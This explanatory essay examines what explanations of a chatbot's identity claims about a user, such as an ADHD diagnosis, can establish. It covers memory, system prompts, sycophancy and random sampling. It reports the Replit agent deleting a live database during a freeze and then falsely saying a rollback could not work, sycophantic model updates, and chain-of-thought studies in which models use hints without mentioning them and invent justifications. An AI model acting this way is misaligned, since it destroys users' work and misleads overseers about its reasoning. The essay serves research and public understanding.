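# Why an AI system said what it said about you: what explanations of identity claims can and cannot establish

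## What it means to ask why a system said something about you

Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) systems make identity claims about their users, which are statements about who a particular person is. A system might say that a user is an introvert, probably has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or became who they are because of a hard childhood. Users often want to know why the system made such a claim. Computer scientists have several ways of finding out, including asking the system, changing its input and examining its internal computations. Philosophers and psychologists have worked for far longer on what an explanation is. The question is difficult partly because "why" can mean more than one thing.

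Suppose Hannah has used a chatbot for a year, mostly to draft apologies for late work and to rebuild her schedule after a missed deadline. The chatbot has a memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones. One evening she asks what is going on with her, and the chatbot answers that she shows a strong pattern of ADHD. She asks why it said so.

Hannah received a diagnosis, or something close to one. Other identity claims concern personality ("you are an introvert"), sexual orientation ("you are probably bisexual"), ancestry ("your family likely came from Sicily") or a spiritual type ("you are an old soul"). All of them attribute something lasting to one person, often something the person never stated. "You missed three deadlines in May" reports events and "you sound tired tonight" describes a passing state, so neither is an identity claim, though a chatbot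 may combine them into one. Identity claims differ a good deal in how anyone could check them.

Many identity claims are vague. "A strong pattern of ADHD" could mean that Hannah has the disorder, that her messages resemble those of people who have it, or that she ought to get an assessment. Hannah takes it to mean that she has ADHD, as most people would. Cappelen and Dever (2021) hold in *Making AI Intelligible*, a book on the philosophy of language applied to AI, that nobody can ask for the reasons behind a statement before knowing what was stated.

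### Cause, evidence and arrangement

She may be asking which parts of the input text, and which steps inside the system, caused the answer. She may be asking what evidence from her life makes ADHD likely. Or she may want to know who arranged for a chat about late work to end in a psychiatric term.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose an engineer deletes the stored notes about deadlines, runs the conversation again many times, and the diagnosis never reappears. Hannah has learned something about the cause, but not whether she has ADHD. If a psychiatrist assesses her and confirms the diagnosis, she has her evidence, but the chatbot might give the same answer to anyone who complains about deadlines, in which case it was right about her by luck. If the company publishes its rules, she might learn that memory is on by default, that the chatbot may discuss symptoms,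 and that the people who rated its answers during development preferred direct ones. She would then know who arranged what, but not whether the memory played any part that evening or whether the claim is true.

Philosophers draw similar distinctions for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. Othello's motive is her infidelity, which never happened, and the fact that he believes in it explains his act. The parallel with chatbots is loose, since it is far from clear that a chatbot has motives, and Cappelen and Dever leave open which of these kinds of reason an explanation of an AI system should give. Computer scientists draw a rougher version of the same distinction. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) distinguishes "why" from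 "why-should", and Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a long review of social science research on explanation, separates explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows why a decision is good and need not describe how a person or system reached it.

Cause and evidence are especially easy to confuse in Hannah's case because the chatbot's answer is itself an explanation, that ADHD causes her missed deadlines. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) examines the use of language models, the programs behind chatbots, to explain people's decisions. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, and argues that success at the first two does not amount to the third. A system could correctly predict that Hannah will miss her next deadline and offer a plausible psychological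 story without having identified what makes her miss deadlines. Wang adds that a reasoning trace can be faithful to the model's own computation without being faithful to what shaped the person's decision. So even a perfect account of what caused the chatbot's answer would describe only the chatbot, and Hannah would still have to find out some other way whether ADHD explains her missed deadlines.

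The question of arrangement concerns the circumstances surrounding Hannah and the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, call explanations of this kind "socio-structural" and borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher who grades on a curve decides beforehand to award a single A, and Mary gets it. "She wrote an original and thoughtful final" is an inadequate answer to why she got an A, because without the curve several students might have had one. Something similar may be true for Hannah. If the chatbot's makers rewarded it for naming a condition rather than asking another question, her messages explain at most which condition it named, and the makers' choice explains why it named one at all.

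Smart and Kasirzadeh also sketch a medical example. An algorithm that predicts hospital readmission underestimates the risk for some racial groups, and inspecting the model shows that last year's healthcare costs are an important factor. This explanation is correct but incomplete. People who could not afford care had low costs but stayed ill, and inspecting the model could not reveal that.

### How the answer comes out

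A language model turns text into more text in small steps. The input is Hannah's question, the conversation so far, the stored notes and usually some company instructions that she never sees. The software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer combines the previous layer's results using fixed weights to produce new numbers, which make up the model's internal activity.

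The calculation ends with a probability for every token that could follow. Suppose that after "you show a strong pattern of", the model assigns 40 percent to "ADHD", 25 percent to "avoidance" and 10 percent to "burnout". The software picks one token, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token, until the answer is complete. With these figures, Hannah would have read something other than "ADHD" six times out of ten. More capable systems still work this way. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes GPT 5.1, then the most successful model in OpenAI's GPT series, as still a token completion model.

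The same thing happens when Hannah asks why. Her question and the earlier answer become part of the input, and the model produces a likely continuation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes this output as a justification at the level of content, with no trace of the internal activity behind the first answer. The justification may be a good one, but it is not a record of how the model produced the first answer.

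The weights are set by training rather than by a programmer. The software repeatedly compares the network's output with a target, computes the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This is one reason people call such a system a black box: they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow how one leads to the other. Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with a fictional mortgage applicant, Lucie, whose bank rejects her because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the whole network, which has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 weighted connections, and lets her watch it turn her data, some 100,000 whole numbers, into the score. She still doesn't understand why she got a 550. When she points to a number in the middle, 13,483, and asks what it means about her creditworthiness, the bank replies that it means nothing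 by itself.

Modern language models have hundreds of billions of weights, on the order of a million times as many as SmartCredit. Hannah also can't see the chatbot's weights, since companies commonly keep them private. But Lucie's case suggests that seeing them would not, on its own, help Hannah much.

### Studying the model and explaining the answer

Researchers use "interpretability" and "explanation" loosely. Miller equates interpretability with explainability, while others try to distinguish them. In the narrower sense, interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent and how they lead to outputs. An explanation of an output, by contrast, is an account of why the model gave a particular answer, however someone arrived at that account.

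Either can exist without the other. A researcher might discover that a certain group of internal numbers rises whenever a text concerns psychiatry. That would be a real finding about the model, but it would not yet explain why Hannah got her answer. The engineer who deletes the notes and reruns the conversation explains something about her answer without looking inside the model.

Cappelen and Dever go further and doubt that studying a system's internals is the right way to explain what it says. People have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing how their brains are wired, so knowledge of internal structure is unnecessary for explanation, and they find it tempting to conclude that it is also irrelevant. The argument works better for evidence than for cause. They think Lucie is owed a justifying reason, and a credit score or a diagnosis can be justified without mentioning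 neurons. But people may be wrong about what caused their own decisions. Wang, drawing on cognitive science, points out that they may lack direct access to the processes that shaped their judgments. If Hannah wants to know whether an old stored note tipped the answer, she cannot learn that from a good argument that she has ADHD.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right or whether the explanation is faithful.

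Suppose the chatbot tells Hannah that it said ADHD because she misses deadlines, loses track of time and starts more projects than she finishes. This sounds right, and a doctor might find it relevant. Now suppose that she asked about a friend's ADHD medication in March, that the software stored a note about it, and that removing only this note would have changed the answer to burnout. The explanation is then plausible but unfaithful, because it leaves out what made the difference. "Because you asked about your friend's medication in March" would be far more faithful, but Hannah might refuse to believe it, since it is no reason to think that she has ADHD. A complete printout of the arithmetic would be more faithful still, but she could do as little with it as Lucie could. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations in general,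 that one can faithfully track the model and still be too technical for anybody to act on.

Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not have needed the explanation. Expertise does help people judge plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor spots the flaw, but the doctor's medical knowledge does not show whether the explanation matches the model's computation.

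An explanation's usefulness doesn't prove that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights parts of a text to explain its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because they would learn to trust the output when meaningful words are highlighted, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its output.

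*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) holds that a test of an explanation must at least be able to refute it, since a test that nothing can fail would approve any explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that meets this condition. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In their example, two heart patients have profiles that differ only in age. If the model gives them different answers, age mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention it. In Hannah's case, the explanation about deadlines and lost time would lead an observer to expect the same diagnosis with the March note removed. In this hypothetical, removing the note changes the diagnosis, so the observer would be wrong.

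Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation, so anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given set of similar inputs. Researchers have to measure how faithful chatbots' own explanations are.

### Why this and not that

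Even a faithful explanation can answer the wrong question. Miller's review found wide agreement among philosophers and psychologists that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually the thing they expected. A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is something that did not happen. People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she did not leave it closed, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning. "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, because being hot is equally a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

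"Because you miss deadlines" has the same defect if Hannah's foil is burnout, since people with burnout miss deadlines too. She may have other foils in mind. Miller reports that the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguish contrasts between properties (why ADHD and not burnout), between objects (why her and not a colleague who writes the same sort of messages) and between times (why tonight and not last month). They also think that some why-questions, typically those asked out of curiosity, have no foil and call for the whole causal story. Most authors Miller reviews disagree, but on either view naming the foil makes the explainer's task easier, because only the differences between the two cases then matter.

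*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, from contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes. The two are hard to tell apart when a system can only answer yes or no, but the difference is clearer with a chatbot, which can answer almost anything. "Without the March note, the answer would have been burnout" is counterfactual. "ADHD rather than burnout, because your trouble with deadlines goes back to primary school" is contrastive, and it concerns the evidence for ADHD, whatever role Hannah's schooldays played in the computation. If she wants to know why the chatbot gave her a diagnosis at all rather than suggesting she see a doctor, she will probably have to ask the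 company.

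## What produces a chatbot's statement about a person

Several causes combined to make the chatbot tell Hannah that she shows a strong pattern of ADHD: the wording of her question, the earlier conversation, the notes in memory, the company's hidden instructions, the tendencies the model acquired in training, and a random draw among possible words. Hannah can see some of these and the company can see more, but there are a few that nobody can currently see in full.

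### The question and the conversation

Hannah can read her own question, but she can't tell how much its wording affected the answer. She asked "What is going on with me?", which presupposes that something is. If she had written "I'm sure I have ADHD", the model would have had a claim to agree with. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that made doubtful claims, and varied how open the writer seemed to disagreement. The models wrongly went along with 34.2 percent of the messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0 percent of those whose writers seemed open to it.

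Everything above the question on Hannah's screen is also input. She can scroll up and read it, but some of its effects would be hard to guess. In the same study, a long personal conversation before the question made models more agreeable, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long run of unrelated math and science questions made them less agreeable. These shifts were only one to three percentage points.

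### From messages to a profile

Memory is harder to inspect. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps that lead from a message to a profile. Software first extracts facts the user stated, which is roughly what chatbots store as memories. A model then combines those facts with general knowledge to infer attributes the user never stated. In the paper's example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. The software extracts the fact that she wanted help with this email, and from that a model can infer something about her role at work, her relationship with her manager and her health.

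The researchers built a tool that carries out both steps on a person's exported ChatGPT history. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client handoff tonight. The tool infers, with 78 percent confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick. Eighteen ChatGPT users rated 215 such inferences about themselves and judged 77.2 percent accurate, although they had picked about half of the inferences because those stood out. The tool shows what a model could infer from someone's history, but ChatGPT may not have made the same inferences.

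In Hannah's case, "missed a deadline in May" would be an extracted fact and "may have ADHD" would be an inferred attribute. The chatbot might make that inference when she asks her question, or the software might have made it months earlier while updating its stored memory of her. In the second case, the chatbot's answer repeats an old conclusion.

Both steps can go wrong. One participant in the study had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model extract lasting attributes from real conversations and asked people to check them. In 53.9 percent of the 1,225 doubtful cases, the model had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". In 20.3 percent the conversation did not support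 the attribute. In 16.1 percent the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, an error that could turn Hannah's question about a friend's medication into a note that Hannah takes it herself. The checkers often disagreed with one another, so these shares are rough. Zhang and colleagues also found that models judged 20 to 40 percent more attributes relevant to a new request than people did, so a correct note may still enter an answer where it doesn't belong.

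### What ChatGPT stored

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined memory entries that ChatGPT had saved. Eighty users obtained their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. The histories of 65 users contained such entries, 2,050 in total.

Only 4 percent of the entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember something. As far as the researchers could tell, ChatGPT created the other 96 percent on its own. They searched for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and would have missed requests worded differently. The phrases they list are in English, while 48 of the 80 users lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the true share of entries created without a request may be somewhat lower. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about ChatGPT's newer memory system, describes these saved memories as relying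 on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, but Dash and colleagues found that such instructions were rare.

GPT-4o, which the researchers used to classify the entries, labeled 52 percent of them as containing psychological information. Most of this information concerned desires and goals, but one entry recorded that a user had been feeling lonely, and another recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. About a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI says in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks.

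Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of words in an entry that also occurred somewhere in the user's history. The other 16 percent therefore represents unmatched words, not invented memories, and much of it may be harmless rephrasing. The 84 percent may also overstate how much came from users, because the history included earlier memory entries, so a word that ChatGPT had introduced could count as grounded. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it, the match fell to 47 percent.

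In a second, more informative test, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. For example, one user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some low ratings may be unfair because GPT-4o did not see files that users had uploaded. On this test, nearly a quarter of the entries went beyond what the user had written, usually by a small and plausible inference.

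Users can read saved memories as a list. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also compiled memory from many past conversations in the background, and in June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system built around this process. Users of the new system see a summary, which OpenAI says may not include every detail or source that memory can draw on. According to OpenAI's help pages, remembered details from past chats can also change over time. Hannah might therefore look for the March note and not find it, even if it shaped the answer she received. Only the company could establish which notes the model received that evening, and only if it kept a record.

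Memory can also contain the chatbot's own guesses. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with an assistant. In more than a third of the replies written with access to memory, the assistant mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session. The simulated users usually did not correct these remarks. The model that summarised each session then recorded some of the assistant's assumptions as facts about the user, although it had been told to record only what the user had said. Few of the details carried forward were wrong, but uncorrected errors became entrenched.

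A language model played these users, and their attributes were demographic, such as income and marital status, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with diagnoses. The mechanism would still apply to Hannah. If the chatbot wrote in April that "with an ADHD brain, shorter tasks help", and she took the advice without commenting on the premise, ADHD could have entered the chatbot's memory of her even though she never said she had it.

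### The company's instructions

A system prompt, a set of instructions that Hannah never sees, usually comes before her text. The company can read and change it at any time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in April of that year, an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Late on a Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an older model. Someone who asked the same question on Saturday and again on Monday morning could have received different answers because of an instruction they never saw. In Hannah's case, an instruction to be direct and avoid follow-up questions might have been enough to make the model give a diagnosis instead of asking, "have you talked to a doctor about this?"

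### Training and the tendency to agree

Training determines which continuations are likely. According to the same post, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from large amounts of text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write answers to many prompts, rates them using several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

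That last signal, a thumbs-up, doesn't show whether someone liked an answer because it was right or because it flattered them. If agreeable answers get slightly better ratings, each adjustment makes the model slightly more likely to agree with users, even when they are wrong. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the term only for inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right.

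In April 2025, OpenAI released a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this addition, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's standard tests looked good and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

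There is less evidence that people generally reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of judgments in which people compared a model's possible answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. In the third collection, when users made unsupported claims about themselves, people tended to prefer the less agreeable answer, by 7.7 points. This counts against the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to confirm whatever users believe about themselves. But the researchers did not train a model on these judgments, so their results don't show how much a small preference grows in training.

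Companies can also use another language model to rate answers, and its instructions may accidentally reward agreement. In one study, researchers asked a model to write grading criteria for "user-centricity", and the criteria rewarded answers that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". They trained a small model with criteria for 20 such values, and again with criteria for the opposite of each value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent after training on the values and 36.9 percent after training on their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

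### Does memory make it worse?

Giving a chatbot information about a user often makes its advice overly agreeable, though the effect depends heavily on the model. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 American students and had five models give personal advice with and without context from those conversations. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but that model became more agreeable when it received the conversations themselves. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either.

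Bhattacharjee and colleagues made a tighter comparison by using invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the increase apparently came from the profile matching the user rather than from the extra text. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

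A model with memory may also agree with a user's false claim about what it remembers. *OP-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such assistants, includes questions about plausible but false memories to see whether the assistant confirms something it has no record of. If Hannah wrote "as I told you, I was like this at school" when she had not told it, a sycophantic model might accept this and count her schooldays as evidence.

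These experiments mostly measure agreement with what a user believes or has done, and Hannah never claimed to have ADHD. Sycophancy helps to explain the answer she got only if something in her messages or profile suggested she would welcome the diagnosis. She might well have welcomed it after a year of apologising for late work, since it would make the lateness less her fault.

The company can look up its training data and reward signals, but tracing a single answer back to them is much harder. OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed in the April update, yet its early assessment was only that each change "may have played a part". Nobody can currently tell from the weights how training made "ADHD" likely in Hannah's conversation.

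### The random draw

Hannah might have received a different answer from the same model with the same input, because the software picks each token by a weighted random choice. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes temperature, the setting that controls how random this choice is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

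In the earlier example, "ADHD" has a probability of 40 percent, "avoidance" 25 percent and "burnout" 10 percent. If 25 other tokens have 1 percent each, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares them and rescales the results to total 100 percent, which gives "ADHD" 68 percent, "avoidance" 27 percent and "burnout" 4 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "ADHD" approaches 100 percent. Users can't always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5, for example, does not let them.

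Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. A server usually processes Hannah's request in a batch with requests from strangers, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they add. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation to batching. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialised software that avoids this variation by producing identical outputs however the server groups the requests.

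*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. At temperature zero, about 24 percent of GPT-4o mini's runs and about 9 percent of a small Llama model's runs produced distinct outputs. At 0.7, almost every run did. Many of these differences may be only in phrasing, which wouldn't concern Hannah. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that small variations in the computation matter most for tokens with a probability between 20 and 80 percent and hardly at all near 0 or 100. In the example, "ADHD" has a probability of 40 percent, which is in the sensitive range.

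So chance may be part of the reason the chatbot named ADHD in Hannah's case. If it names ADHD in 40 of 100 repeated runs, the other causes explain why it does so that often, but only the random draw explains why Hannah's run was one of the 40. If the company didn't record the probabilities and the draw, someone could still estimate the probabilities from repeated runs, but nobody could recover the draw.

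A word chosen by chance can also have lasting effects. If a chatbot writes "ADHD", its next sentences are likely to support that diagnosis, and if the software then stores the diagnosis in memory, later conversations begin with it.

### What a complete account would contain

A complete causal account of the statement that Hannah shows a strong pattern of ADHD would have to contain:

- the full text that the model received that evening, including the system prompt and every note from memory;
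- the origin of each note, meaning the message it came from, whether Hannah stated the fact or a model inferred it, and whether it began as a guess by the chatbot;
- the exact version of the model and its temperature setting;
- the probabilities of "ADHD" and its rivals, and of the earlier words that steered the answer towards naming a condition at all;
- how far each part of the input raised or lowered those probabilities, which someone would have to find out by changing the input;
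- the computation inside the model that led from the input to the probabilities, including anything it represented about Hannah;
- the training examples and reward signals that made a psychiatric term a likely reply to a conversation about late work;
- the random draw that picked "ADHD", and any rounding differences that came from other people's requests in the same batch.

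## Asking the system for its reasons

The easiest way for Hannah to find out why the chatbot gave her a diagnosis is to type "why did you say that?" Researchers call the reply a self-explanation, meaning the reasons a model gives in words for its own answer. The reply arrives in seconds and usually reads well, but how much it reveals about the earlier answer depends on what the software does with her question.

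### A second run of the model

Like any other message, Hannah's question starts a new run of the model. The input now includes the diagnosis and whatever notes the memory system selects this time, but not the probabilities or the random draw that produced "ADHD".

The second request may also differ from the first in ways Hannah would not notice. If the memory system supplied the March note about her friend's medication for the first request but not the second, the model has to explain the answer without the text that decided it. The company might even pass the second request to a different model, which would then write reasons for an answer it never produced.

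Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such a reply is not an explanation in the sense that most researchers use. A "mechanismal" explanation would have to refer to the training data, weights or internal activity that produced the output. When asked for reasons, a model runs again and produces text that resembles a justification. If it can't access information about the first run, it can't report that information. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the thing it is supposed to explain. On this view, asking for the answer and the reasons in one message may lead to a better argued answer, but the reasons still aren't grounded in the mechanism.

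Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and that legal databases contained them. This answer came from the same source as the cases, so it added no evidence.

Sarkar's argument depends on the "if", and a model does have some access to its earlier processing. As it processes each token, it can use the internal numbers computed for earlier ones. When Hannah asks why, the software either reuses these numbers for the old part of the conversation or computes them again from the same text, with almost the same result. So the internal activity that came just before "ADHD" is available again while the model writes its reasons, if the same model handles both requests and the old input is still there. That activity may carry traces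 of what favoured "ADHD" over "burnout".

So a model could, in principle, base an explanation of itself on its internal activity. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because the people and models that rate a reply see only its text and can't compare it with that activity. Direct tests of models' self-knowledge are needed to find out whether they actually use this access.

### Grok and Replit

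In August 2025, X, Elon Musk's social network, briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) describes Grok's replies when users asked why. One reply attributed the suspension to Grok's statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Others cited technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or wrong answers that users had flagged. Grok told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters, which had led to blunt statements about Gaza. Gizmodo counted at least three contradictory answers.

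Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know the reason for it. He had an interest in playing the matter down, and the company gave no official explanation, so outsiders can't tell which of Grok's explanations was right, if any. But a decision to suspend an account isn't recorded in a model's weights. Unless the reason reached Grok's input, for example through someone's post, Grok could only give the kind of reason for which platforms usually suspend accounts. AFP also mentions an earlier controversy in which someone had modified Grok's instructions. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have done it, Grok named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, a guess that anyone who followed the news could have made.

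A month before the suspension, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run commands without permission and had panicked in response to empty queries. It also claimed that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the system, would not work.

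Lemkin recovered the data anyway. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible but that it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes.

Lemkin could check some of the agent's claims. The database was gone and the freeze had been in force, so that part of the confession was accurate. He tried the rollback and found that the agent's claim about it was false. But he had no way to check its claim that it had panicked. People who destroy something at work often write afterwards that they panicked, and a model trained on human writing is likely to give the same explanation, whatever led to the command. Hannah would have no way to check her chatbot's explanation either if it wrote that it "noticed a pattern in how you talk about time".

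These are anecdotes about systems under unusual questioning, but experiments on ordinary tasks have found a similar problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) had models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights explain their previous output on three classification tasks, either by picking out parts of the input or by describing a changed input. Their explanations largely agreed with human judgment, but the reasoning people perceived in them differed from the models' actual reasoning.

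### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought, which is text they use to reason before they answer. Each token of this text becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the reasoning can influence the answer. If the model writes "she loses track of time, which fits ADHD better than burnout" before it replies to Hannah, that sentence probably makes "ADHD" more likely in the reply. A reason the model writes after the reply can't have influenced it in this way.

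Still, the answer may not depend on the reasoning, since the model might have written "ADHD" anyway. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the stated reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the reasoning reflects how the model decided. Researchers can test causal faithfulness by deleting part of the reasoning or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. The paper cites earlier studies in which models did not reliably use their reasoning.

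Explanatory faithfulness is harder to test because a researcher has to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so researchers usually plant one. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added features to the prompt that pushed models towards particular answers, and the models' reasoning didn't mention these features. On questions about social groups, models gave answers that matched stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotype. Those models are long out of date, but other researchers have kept using the design.

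In April 2025 Anthropic published an experiment of this kind with two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint about the answer and then with one. For example, they told the models that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or hid the answer in what looked like technical data about the question. Some hints were correct and others were deliberately wrong. After checking that a model had used a hint, the researchers looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought.

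When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 mentioned it 39 percent of the time. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting hints to save space. They also mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

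Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its reasoning would also disclose more. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases. Instead, they often made up an argument for the wrong answer. In one example from Anthropic, a hint marks "fish" as the answer to a question about what increases cancer risk, and the model argues at length that fish is the correct answer.

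Hannah's March note resembles such a hint. It is in the input, it could influence the answer, and the system could give a respectable argument without mentioning it. But Anthropic notes limits to its result. The researchers tested only a few kinds of hint on models from two companies, and quizzes with planted hints are artificial. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. A model that can only solve a task by writing out the steps may be unable to avoid mentioning what it relies on.

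### What has changed since

Experiments with planted hints have become less informative. Mayne and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, in which the company says it has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". They attribute this to what they call the vanishing signal problem. A test that relies on catching a model in a mistake stops producing results once the model rarely makes that mistake, even if its explanations are no more faithful than before.

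Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2026 still follow some wrong hints, though the Claude models do so less than older ones did. Some of the newest GPT models rarely mention the hints they follow. The measured share of faithful answers depends heavily on which language model judges whether a chain of thought mentions the hint. With a newer model as the judge, R1's reasoning looks far more faithful than it did in Anthropic's experiment. The figures of 25 and 39 percent are therefore good evidence that models leave out things they used, but poor estimates of how often they do so.

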